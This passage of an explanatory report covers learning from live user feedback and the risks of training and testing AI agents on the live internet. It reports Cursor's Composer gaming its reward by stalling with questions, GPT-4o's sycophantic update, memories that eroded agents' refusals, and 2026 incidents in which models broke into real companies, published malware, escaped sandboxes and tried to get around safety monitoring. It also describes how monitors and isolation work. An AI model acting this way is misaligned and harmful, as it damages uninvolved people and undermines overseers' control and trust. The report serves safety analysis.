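This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises reward will withhold any suggestion less likely than that to be accepted. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

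The training calculation is valid only for reactions to the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to give users the new version and collect fresh reactions. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Exploration does little harm here, because a bad trial takes only a moment of the programmer's attention and no code changes unless the programmer presses the key.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if people had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70.

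### A new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is harder to score because one request can lead to many edits. The editor records how people respond to Composer's work, and Cursor turns these records into rewards. Each five-hour cycle uses billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Simulated programming environments are still the main way to train such models, according to Jackson and colleagues, so live use refines a model that can already program.

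In a live comparison, the updated Composer 1.5 did slightly better than the version before it. Its edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, people sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor gave no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are probably close to the signals that Composer trained on. If so, those gains show that training raised the scores it targeted, and are weaker evidence that the software got better. Cursor has since released Composer 2 and 2.5, as DeepLearning.AI reports in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

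Besides issuing invalid commands, Composer learned to avoid bad scores by asking the user clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Suppose that an edit the user keeps earns 1, an edit the user rejects earns −1, and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so asking a question scores better. If the user's answer leaves that chance below 50%, asking another question still scores better than making the edit.

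Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but there it works as intended because the programmer keeps typing, whereas Composer's user has asked for an edit and is waiting for it. If Cursor had not intervened, the share of replies with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor found this trick through its own monitoring and changed the reward, although live users are supposed to make such tricks hard to get away with.

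### How realistic simulated users are

Cursor's main argument for learning from live use is that simulated users are never quite like real ones. Two studies from 2026 support this claim but only partly support the conclusion that assistants should learn from live use.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing customers of an airline or a shop. The people and the models were given the same 165 tasks and dealt with the same customer-service agent. The models were more polite and more forthcoming than the people. For example, 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A person might open by saying they need help with a return, while a model would give a full name, email address, order number and date.

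This made the agent's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Stronger models were not reliably more lifelike. Telling one model how real customers behave made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall likeness score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The people were also playing a role, so they were imperfect stand-ins for customers with their own money at stake.

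A bad simulated user could still be good enough for training an assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) by training copies of one small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. One simulated user was a language model told to act as a user, and another was a model trained on the users' side of a large collection of real conversations. In the final test, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

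The assistant trained with the role-player won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, so people could detect no benefit from the training. The assistant trained with the data-based simulator won 58.1%. Training with the role-player had appeared to work well because it raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 in conversations with that same role-player. In conversations with the data-based simulator, however, that assistant scored only 72.9, while the one trained with the simulator scored 82.5.

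Cursor is right that simulated users can mislead, but a simulator built from old records recovered some of the benefit without experiments on live users. On a separate set of real requests, the choice of simulator made the most difference in creative writing and no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where answers are more often either right or wrong. Those requests were questions to a chatbot, which are very different from the work of an agent that spends hours in a company's code. Zhou and colleagues likewise warn that their findings may not extend to coding. Neither study compared a data-based simulator with live learning, which would show whether Cursor needs to learn from live users.

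### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Learning from real users can also make an assistant behave worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave the details. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial by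 itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The results of the tests before release were mostly good. The offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a live trial, a small group of users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, which it later called the wrong decision.

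By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI reduced the worst of the behaviour by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday the company began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some people had therefore used the sycophantic model for four or five days.

OpenAI calls its analysis an early assessment and has not published separate tests of each change. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

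### Why approval was the wrong measure

The thumbs data came from real people in real conversations, so it had no sim-to-real gap. The fault was using approval as a measure of benefit. The two usually agree, since a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but they differ when a user dislikes a helpful reply.

Suppose someone asks about a risky plan to leave their job, and the reward is a weighted average of benefit and approval, each scored from 0 to 1.

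| Reply | Benefit | Approval | Reward, 20% weight on approval | Reward, 50% weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The flattering reply scores highest once approval has more than about 44% of the weight. Several changes that each add a little to approval's weight could pass their separate tests and together push it past that threshold. Collecting more feedback wouldn't help, because it would only make the measurement of approval more precise.

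The live trial had the same weakness as the training. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, people's preferences between two replies, and how much they used ChatGPT. A model trained to win approval should do well on all of these. Testing network defenders in the same digital twin that supplied their training data has a similar problem.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained chat models to attract "Love" reactions and compared three versions that gave these reactions different weights. In a live experiment, each version answered at least a million messages from real users. The more weight the reactions had, the more of them the model received. The version with the highest weight also began ending conversations unnecessarily. Reactions rose most in role-play, companionship and support with relationships, where it is hard to check whether a reply was good for the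 user.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, still found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in May 2026. The figures don't show whether user feedback caused it.

People can also misjudge whether an assistant has completed a task. In Zhou and colleagues' study, an automatic check compared the company's database after each conversation with the correct result. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. Some of the disagreement comes from known errors in the benchmark, and an agent may solve a problem in a way the check doesn't recognise. But a customer who can't see the database has little way of knowing that a booking went wrong.

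### Learning through stored experience

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes one way for an agent to learn from stored experience. After the agent finishes a task, a language model judges whether it succeeded. The agent then writes short lessons, which are strategies drawn from successes or warnings drawn from failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. For each new task, the program finds the lessons with the most similar text and adds them to the agent's instructions.

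Ouyang and colleagues tested this on WebArena, a set of tasks on copied websites. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, the success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% and the average number of steps fell from 9.7 to 8.3. The success rates of two stronger models rose by 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points. Nobody told the agent whether it had really succeeded, so the gains came despite any mistakes the judging model made.

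A deployed assistant can often get a better signal from its customers. *Learning on the Job* tested an agent on 97 banking tasks with simulated customers, four times each. The agent solved 1.6 times as many as without memory when it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 2.6 times as many when it also received the correct steps after a failure. Because the tasks were repeated, these results measure memory for known problems more than skill at new ones. Of the 84 tasks the agent had never solved without memory, it solved only 22 after receiving the correct steps. The agent could save lessons only after a conversation had ended and the result was known, which kept confident mistakes out of its memory.

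*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that such systems take notes rather than learn, because the model is no more competent than before when the right note is missing. Even so, an agent whose weights stay fixed may not keep behaving as it did when its developers tested it.

### How stored experience makes agents less safe

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether an agent that learns from its own work becomes less safe. A coding agent worked through a standard set of software problems three times and collected strategies. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with the strategies in its instructions. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

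Another test examined how agents apply lessons about what pleases people. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their ratings. In one medical case, a history of good ratings for reassurance led a model to suggest deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Across seven leading models, the agents chose an action that fit the pattern of good ratings but harmed the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average. They never did so without the histories. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so the result shows that agents are susceptible but doesn't estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

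A longer simulation shows how such a history can arise. A customer-service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and every ten rounds the researchers gave it ten test questions. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then connected refunds with high ratings. One simulation can't show how common such collapses are, but it shows that a single record can be enough to cause one. Systems such as *MemRL* (2026), which use feedback to decide which stored episodes to retrieve, could strengthen this kind of error if the feedback is a customer's rating.

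Shao and colleagues' simplest remedy was to tell the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. With this instruction, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. The misleading histories caused harmful choices in 51.4% of cases, down from 71.8%.

Experience can make an agent less safe even when it isn't misleading. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models memories from harmless tasks only, then tested them with harmful requests on three benchmarks. The rate of unsafe behaviour rose in all 21 comparisons. With ReasoningBank as the memory, GPT-4o carried out 51% of harmful web tasks, up from 37%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 22%, up from 17%. Longer instructions can also change a model's behaviour, so the researchers replaced the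 memories with ordinary instructions of equal length. The rates were then 38% and 17%, close to the original rates.

The likely explanation is that memories of completed tasks contain advice on how to finish a job but nothing about when to refuse. In some cases, the notes instead helped a model format its commands correctly, so it could carry out harmful tasks that it had previously failed to complete. Adding memories of refused requests limited the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. Hostile users can also corrupt such memories.

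### When the system changes its own data

People who use an assistant learn what it is good at, change what they ask and stop using it if they dislike it. The next version then trains on reactions that the previous one influenced.

Suppose a service has 1,000 users. Half like flattery and approve of 90% of flattering replies, while the other half approve of only 30%. Everyone approves of 65% of candid replies, so at first candid replies get more approval than flattering ones, which average 60%. Then an update makes the assistant flattering by mistake, and 250 of the people who dislike flattery leave. Among the 750 who remain, flattering replies get (500 × 90% + 250 × 30%) / 750 = 70% approval, which is now higher than the rate for candid replies, although nobody has changed their mind. A live trial on the remaining users would appear to support the mistaken update, and further training would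 drive away more of the people whose reactions could correct it.

The same thing can happen when people stay but change their habits. If an agent gives refunds easily, customers may learn to ask for them and to give low ratings when refused. The link the agent learned between refunds and high ratings then becomes stronger than it was at the start. Randomly assigning customers to the old or new version of the agent doesn't solve this if customers talk to one another, because those who deal with the old version will also hear that refunds are easy to get.

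### Consent and privacy

People whose reactions train an assistant are taking part in an experiment, often without knowing it. Puffer's viewers had at least signed up for a study. Cursor's two posts on live learning don't discuss whether its users know about the training or can refuse. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and, in some cases, to test new versions first with volunteers. Testing with volunteers solves part of the consent problem, but they may not be typical users, so a good result with them is weaker evidence about everyone else.

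The data can be very private. OpenAI says that people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and programmers give coding agents access to their employers' code. A user who agrees to the use of a conversation can't agree on behalf of the partner or colleague it describes. Stored lessons add another risk if agents share them. In *Learning on the Job*, every agent connected to the memory can read what the others have written, even when they serve different users. A careless note about one user could therefore appear in another's conversation.

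Protecting privacy also limits what researchers can learn. Suh and colleagues restricted their volunteers to writing tasks to keep personal information out of the study. The precaution was sensible, but it excluded the personal conversations in which what users approve of is most likely to differ from what benefits them.

### Slower checks on fast learning

A company can release each new version to a small share of its users first and extend it only if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people a bad update reaches, but only if the early stage measures the harm. OpenAI's early stage did not measure sycophancy, and the company has now added tests for it. OpenAI also says it will block a release over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if the live trial looks good and the only evidence is testers' impressions.

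Comparing each version with the previous one can miss a slow decline. If every update makes the advice 0.5% worse, no single comparison is likely to detect it, but after 100 updates the advice is about 39% worse (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). A company that releases a version every five hours could make 100 updates in three weeks. It can catch the decline by keeping a random group of *held-out users* on an old version for months and comparing them with everyone else. It also has to count the people who leave either group, or it will repeat the mistake in the flattery example. The held-out users miss any improvements, and as the video trials showed, detecting small differences takes a very large amount of use.

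Companies should also measure success late enough to see the consequences, for example by checking whether code still works a month later or whether a customer had to call again about the same problem. These results arrive too slowly for Cursor's method, which needs reactions to the current version. If a bug appears after three weeks, about 100 newer versions may have replaced the one that wrote it. But companies can still use delayed results to test whether the fast reward predicts anything useful and to justify withdrawing a version. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but more informative as agents take on longer tasks, because people will judge finished work instead of single edits.

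A longer trial doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of chat models trained partly on real use in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long live trials, seven of eight new models raised engagement, and the best increased its depth by 19.4%. People may chat more because they enjoy it or because they find it hard to stop, and engagement doesn't distinguish between the two. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction improves on counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it could still reward flattery, which may keep some people happy for years.

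Rolling back to an earlier version limits the damage once somebody notices it. A company needs to keep the old version ready and decide beforehand what would trigger a rollback. OpenAI changed the system prompt as a faster, partial remedy while the full rollback was under way. But a rollback can't undo decisions people made on bad advice, and user reactions collected during the bad period may still be in the data for the next version unless the company removes them. If an assistant learns by storing experience, the operator has to restore its memory as well as the model. The customer-service agent's weights were the same at round 60 as at round 1, so reinstalling the model would have changed nothing. The operator would have had to find and delete the record of the refund, along with any lessons the agent had since drawn from it.

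## Language-model agents on the live internet: the incidents of 2026 and the move offline

A language-model agent with internet access can harm people who never chose to use it, such as the owners of a website it breaks into. Several models caused such harm in 2026 while developers or outside testers were training or testing them.

### Why laboratories gave agents internet access

People want agents that can search, browse and fill in forms, and the live web is the most direct place to practise those skills. It has far more kinds of site than any developer could build, and its content is current. Practice there also has no sim-to-real gap, because the agent will use the same web after release.

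Internet access can make safety tests more realistic too. Before release, developers measure how well a model can break into computers to learn what safeguards it needs. The usual test is a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the model must retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. Real attackers have the internet, so a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. Developers also switch off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because the filters would hide what the model can do.

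This combination is risky. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that such exercises favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and that developers run them many thousands of times. With that many runs, even an unlikely accident will probably happen at some point.

### The incidents of 2026

The table lists the main cases at OpenAI and Anthropic. Dates are publication dates, except for 20 September, which is the date of the incident. Meta has also revealed that a model reached a real organisation during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

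| Date | Who ran the training or test | Internet access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Isolation failed | Models reached the working systems of Hugging Face, another company |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Left open by mistake | Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations |
| 4 August | UK AI Security Institute | Granted | Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs |
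| 9 September | Anthropic | Left open by mistake | A fourth incident, from January, came to light |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Isolation failed after a configuration error | A model got online during training |
| 9 October | Anthropic | Granted, within limits | Claude took unintended actions on real websites |

### Access granted on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise, as was its standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's actions went beyond the intended scope in 9 of the 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 10% to 36%.

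Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, ran commands on a server that had a basic flaw, and accessed data that a site had restricted. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement because Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request. Live practice is supposed to teach agents skills such as filling in forms, but the owner of a real site has to deal with every form an agent submits by mistake.

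### Access left open by mistake

Anthropic's four other incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside partner. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the cases the company found first.

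The most serious damage came from Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Over four runs, it took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Anthropic added in a longer assessment in September that the model had also deleted records. Mythos 5 published malicious software in PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python packages. The software was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the application was real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

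Opus 4.7 and the research model had both struggled to reach the target the exercise was supposed to provide. The faulty exercise gave a persistent model a reason to look for one elsewhere, and the open connection let it do so. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm beforehand that every exercise can be solved.

Live monitoring did not detect any of this, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed either. The company found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 old runs, six of which, or about one in 23,500, had compromised real systems. If every run carried the same independent risk, 1,000 trial runs would have had a 96% chance of showing no problem. However, four of the six runs came from a single exercise, so the risk was concentrated in a few faulty environments. Checking each environment's connections would probably have helped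 more than monitoring more runs.

The search also missed a set of runs, including the one from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of its models' work and found no further incidents of similar severity.

### Isolation that failed

OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a test environment that was supposed to be sealed, and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that the models in both companies' incidents seemed to be trying to complete their assigned tests, not pursuing goals of their own. This is only partly reassuring, since an agent can do serious damage while pursuing an assigned goal.

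Agents also become harder to isolate as they improve. OpenAI has described a model that can work towards an objective for a long time. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. Developers can't simply train this persistence away, because it makes agents useful for long tasks.

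In the smaller incident of 20 September, a configuration error on one server let an OpenAI model get online during a training run. The cause resembles that of Anthropic's incidents, which shows that a failed barrier and a connection left open by mistake can be hard to tell apart.

### How a false label spoils a test

In July Anthropic thought that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. Claude had been told in the prompt that it had no internet access, so it had arguably been reasonable to treat what it found as part of the exercise. By September Anthropic had concluded instead that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

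The clearest support comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each result the model had received from the systems around it to a separate copy of the model, without the earlier context. The copies classified 79% of these results as evidence of real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real after only 1% of its actions. It described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% came from real systems.

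Some discounting would have been sensible. Suppose that the label makes a model 99.9% sure that its environment is simulated, and that each sign of a real system is three times as likely on the real internet as in a good simulation. After ten independent signs, the probability that the environment is real is

3¹⁰ / (3¹⁰ + 999) ≈ 98%

Trust in the label could therefore explain early mistakes, but it could hardly explain a run of almost 1,900 actions. The signs were not fully independent, since a good simulation would imitate many of them at once. Even so, Mythos 5 never ran systematic checks after getting online. The internal research model did run checks, and at first concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet.

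Anthropic also edited the record of the incident and reran the model from chosen points. Adding stronger signs of a real system just before the model committed to publishing the malicious software raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the software by its original route. In 22% of those reruns, it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

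So the label was not the whole cause. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed everything was simulated, stronger signs that it was not should have made it attack less often. The reruns are limited evidence, because another model wrote the simulated responses and the earlier part of each record already contained bad behaviour. The label still gave the model something to cite whenever it met evidence that the systems were real.

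By contrast, Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real but wrongly treated attacking it as part of the exercise. Clues that the attack was unauthorised made the model much less likely to continue. Testers therefore have to make clear both what is real and what the model may do.

Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the new wording still applies if somebody leaves a connection open. The instruction may not be enough on its own during a long run. When a reminder of the exercise's scope came immediately before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. When it had worked for three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in 40%.

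A false label also makes the results hard to interpret. If a model attacks a real system while writing that the system is simulated, the tester can't tell whether it would attack a system it accepted as real. Accurate labels don't fully solve this. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a true simulation and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their lower rate is encouraging, but neither figure measures how often a model would do the same on the real internet.

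### Flawed training environments

A model can also learn to behave badly in a perfectly isolated sandbox, because errors in scoring its work can reward cheating.

Anthropic had this problem well before the July disclosures. In February it discarded three days of training for a model called Mythos Preview, which had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks with no reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward intended for honesty. By spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments in its main training mix for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It returned them to the mix only after fixing them.

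The 10% figure includes other faults besides rewarding cheating, so it does not estimate how many environments rewarded cheating. It may undercount the faults overall, since some escaped detection. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automatic monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

To see how much harm such environments can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones that it knew to be exploitable. It then tested the model in simulated scenarios, some of which drew on the incidents at the UK institute and Hugging Face. Another language model wrote the result of every action, so no real systems were at risk. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety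 monitoring so it could cheat. The same model before this training behaved less badly, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that heavy training on exploitable environments can make a model more willing to do harm to finish a task. It also shows that the effect can spread to situations unlike the training tasks. A stricter comparison would include another copy of the model, trained the same amount on 80 sound environments, to separate the effect of cheating from that of extra training.

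The experiment is weaker evidence about what caused the real incidents. All 80 environments were exploitable, a far higher proportion than in Anthropic's normal training, and all the harm was simulated. Anthropic hypothesizes that its failure to remove every flawed environment contributed to the incidents. Its September investigation found no single root cause of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5. Examples of it appeared in the training records but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. The flawed environments could still have contributed to the other fault Anthropic identified, the willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

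### The move offline

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found signs that Claude had been online. It later paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported that most of this work had resumed by the end of August. The new safeguards included a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person.

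Anthropic's August guidance to partners made isolation the default but still allowed internet access for evaluations that needed it. On 9 October, the company cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute has also stopped enabling internet access by default.

OpenAI moved its training offline as well as its tests. After the incident of 20 September, it paused its main training work for 11 days, and on 23 October it announced the change in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its most advanced models now search and browse a stored copy of the web during training, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*. OpenAI made the change because it considers alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure not yet good enough for live training. It plans to keep training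 offline until better safeguards exist.

By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had already set teams of its strongest models to attack the new barriers, using hundreds of billions of tokens. Some agents escaped the virtual machines meant to contain them, and others passed signals between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI sent fixes to the developers of the software involved and added monitoring. It reported that the agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws that it doesn't know about.

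The rule was still in force in late November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, makes sandboxed environments the main protection during research. The system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's August procedure was much slower. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a problem, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. Together, these steps could take an hour, about as long as Mythos 5's malicious package was online.

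### Cost, practicality and remaining gaps

Isolation and monitoring are expensive. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. In August, many training and testing jobs for its upcoming Astra model were still waiting to move to more secure environments. *eWeek* argues that such costs will make it harder for new companies to build leading models, and that customers will wait longer for new agents. The incidents themselves also led to pauses that held up training and evaluations at both companies.

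Complete isolation is not yet practical. OpenAI still needs some outside connections to run and monitor its tests, as Kitson (2026) notes in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. An operator can misconfigure any of these connections, or a model can exploit it.

A rule against internet access would also have prevented only the incidents in which testers granted access. Anthropic's four break-ins and the breach of Hugging Face happened in environments that were already supposed to be offline. In those cases, it would help more if operators checked and enforced the isolation better. Anthropic advises verifying the configuration before every evaluation and having the model itself look for ways out under close supervision.

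Monitoring can provide a second safeguard when isolation fails. If isolation failed in one run in 1,000, and a monitor missed one in ten of the resulting incidents, one run in 10,000 would have an undetected failure. This assumes that the monitor is no worse than usual when isolation fails. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents, one that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught such behaviour.

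The strongest argument for live access is that it makes tests more valid. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe. The evidence came from runs in which models could reach the real internet, either by mistake or because the UK institute had allowed it. Agents trained and tested offline will still use the live web after release, where they may meet situations that a stored copy can't reproduce. But the people whose systems the models attacked had not agreed to take part in a test. As a compromise, Anthropic's August guidance proposed allowing live access only where testers can reliably detect and stop actions outside the agreed scope. The company's October decision suggests that it does not yet trust its own evaluations to meet that condition.

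## Copied and simulated websites as training grounds

An agent that trains offline, as OpenAI's most advanced models now do, needs a substitute for the live web. Developers use stored pages, working copies of sites, or pages that a language model generates in response to each action. Booking a trip illustrates the differences between them. The agent has to search for flights and a hotel, compare prices, log in, enter the traveller's details, pay, and perhaps change the booking later.

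| Feature of a live travel site | Stored pages | Working copy | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current prices | No, they date from the day of storage | No, the data are usually fixed | No, the prices are invented |
| Logins | No | Possible, but often skipped | Imitated |
| Changing layouts | Only if someone stores the page again | Only if someone rebuilds the site | Varied, but not as the real site varies |
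| Other customers | No | Only if someone scripts them | Only if the model writes them in |
| Lasting consequences | No | Yes, until the next reset | Only while the model keeps track of them |

### Stored pages

An agent can mainly use stored pages to practise reading, such as looking up visa rules, comparing hotel descriptions and finding out which airlines fly a route. It usually can't search for flights on particular dates, because a travel site creates the results page only when a visitor runs the search.

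OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, a help page about a search product for organisations, describes the limits of one stored copy of the web. Pages can be missing, out of date or incomplete, especially if they depend on scripts, an account or personalisation, as most of a travel site does. Results may also lack the date of storage, so the agent can't tell whether a fare is a day or a year old. The page doesn't cover training, and the stored web that OpenAI's models train on may have other limits.

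*Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) records the traffic between a browser and a site and plays it back, so that parts of a stored page still respond to the agent. But if the recording contains only a hotel search for Lisbon in May, the agent can't search for Porto in June. *Weblica* therefore adds sites written by a language model.

### Working copies

A working copy is a sandbox with its own web software and database. *WebArena* (2023), an early example, hosts its own versions of several common kinds of site, built with open-source software that many real sites use and filled with data from real ones. Agents don't face the CAPTCHAs that keep automated visitors out of real sites, and the content doesn't change between tests. Newer replicas imitate particular companies' sites. According to *WAREX* (2025), REAL has 112 tasks on imitations of sites such as Amazon, Uber and LinkedIn.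 *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) rates these replicas as faithful but notes that each task has only one fixed version.

A copied travel site could let an agent search for a flight, pay with imaginary money and find the booking still there when it returns, but in practice developers leave parts out. *WebFactory* (Fan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ten groups of offline sites, including travel sites, where the user is already logged in, CAPTCHAs are off and the data never change. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic system that has copied 244 sites, including Ctrip, a Chinese travel site. The Ctrip copy can reject a login, search for destinations and save a draft booking. On such copies, rooms don't sell out while the agent compares hotels unless someone scripts other customers' bookings.

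Copies are most useful for the steps that an agent must not practise on live sites. For *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) collected demonstrations for Microsoft's web agents on both live sites and copies. On live sites, a language model checked each question that the agent put to a simulated user, and ended the attempt if the answer could lead to a real login, a checkout or the final step of a booking. On the copies, the agent could complete these steps. The system then compared the database before and after, and a language model judged whether the agent had made the intended change and no others. This check would catch an agent that booked the right flight twice. The database returns to its original state after each attempt, so mistakes are harmless, but the agent never has to correct a mistake left over from an earlier attempt.

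A copied website can look right without working properly. Xie and colleagues compared their automatic copies of five sites with copies built with human help. In a blind comparison of 14 page states, the judges preferred the automatic copy in 12 and rated the other two ties. Yet the automatic copies passed only 19 of 30 tests of searches, forms and other functions, while the copies built with human help passed 23.

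Websites are cheap to copy. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) report an average of 83.5 minutes and $3.60 per site, although copying failed for 39 of the 136 sites attempted. Xie and colleagues have not yet tested keeping copies current. They also warn that public access to a site doesn't imply permission to reproduce it.

### Pages made up by a language model

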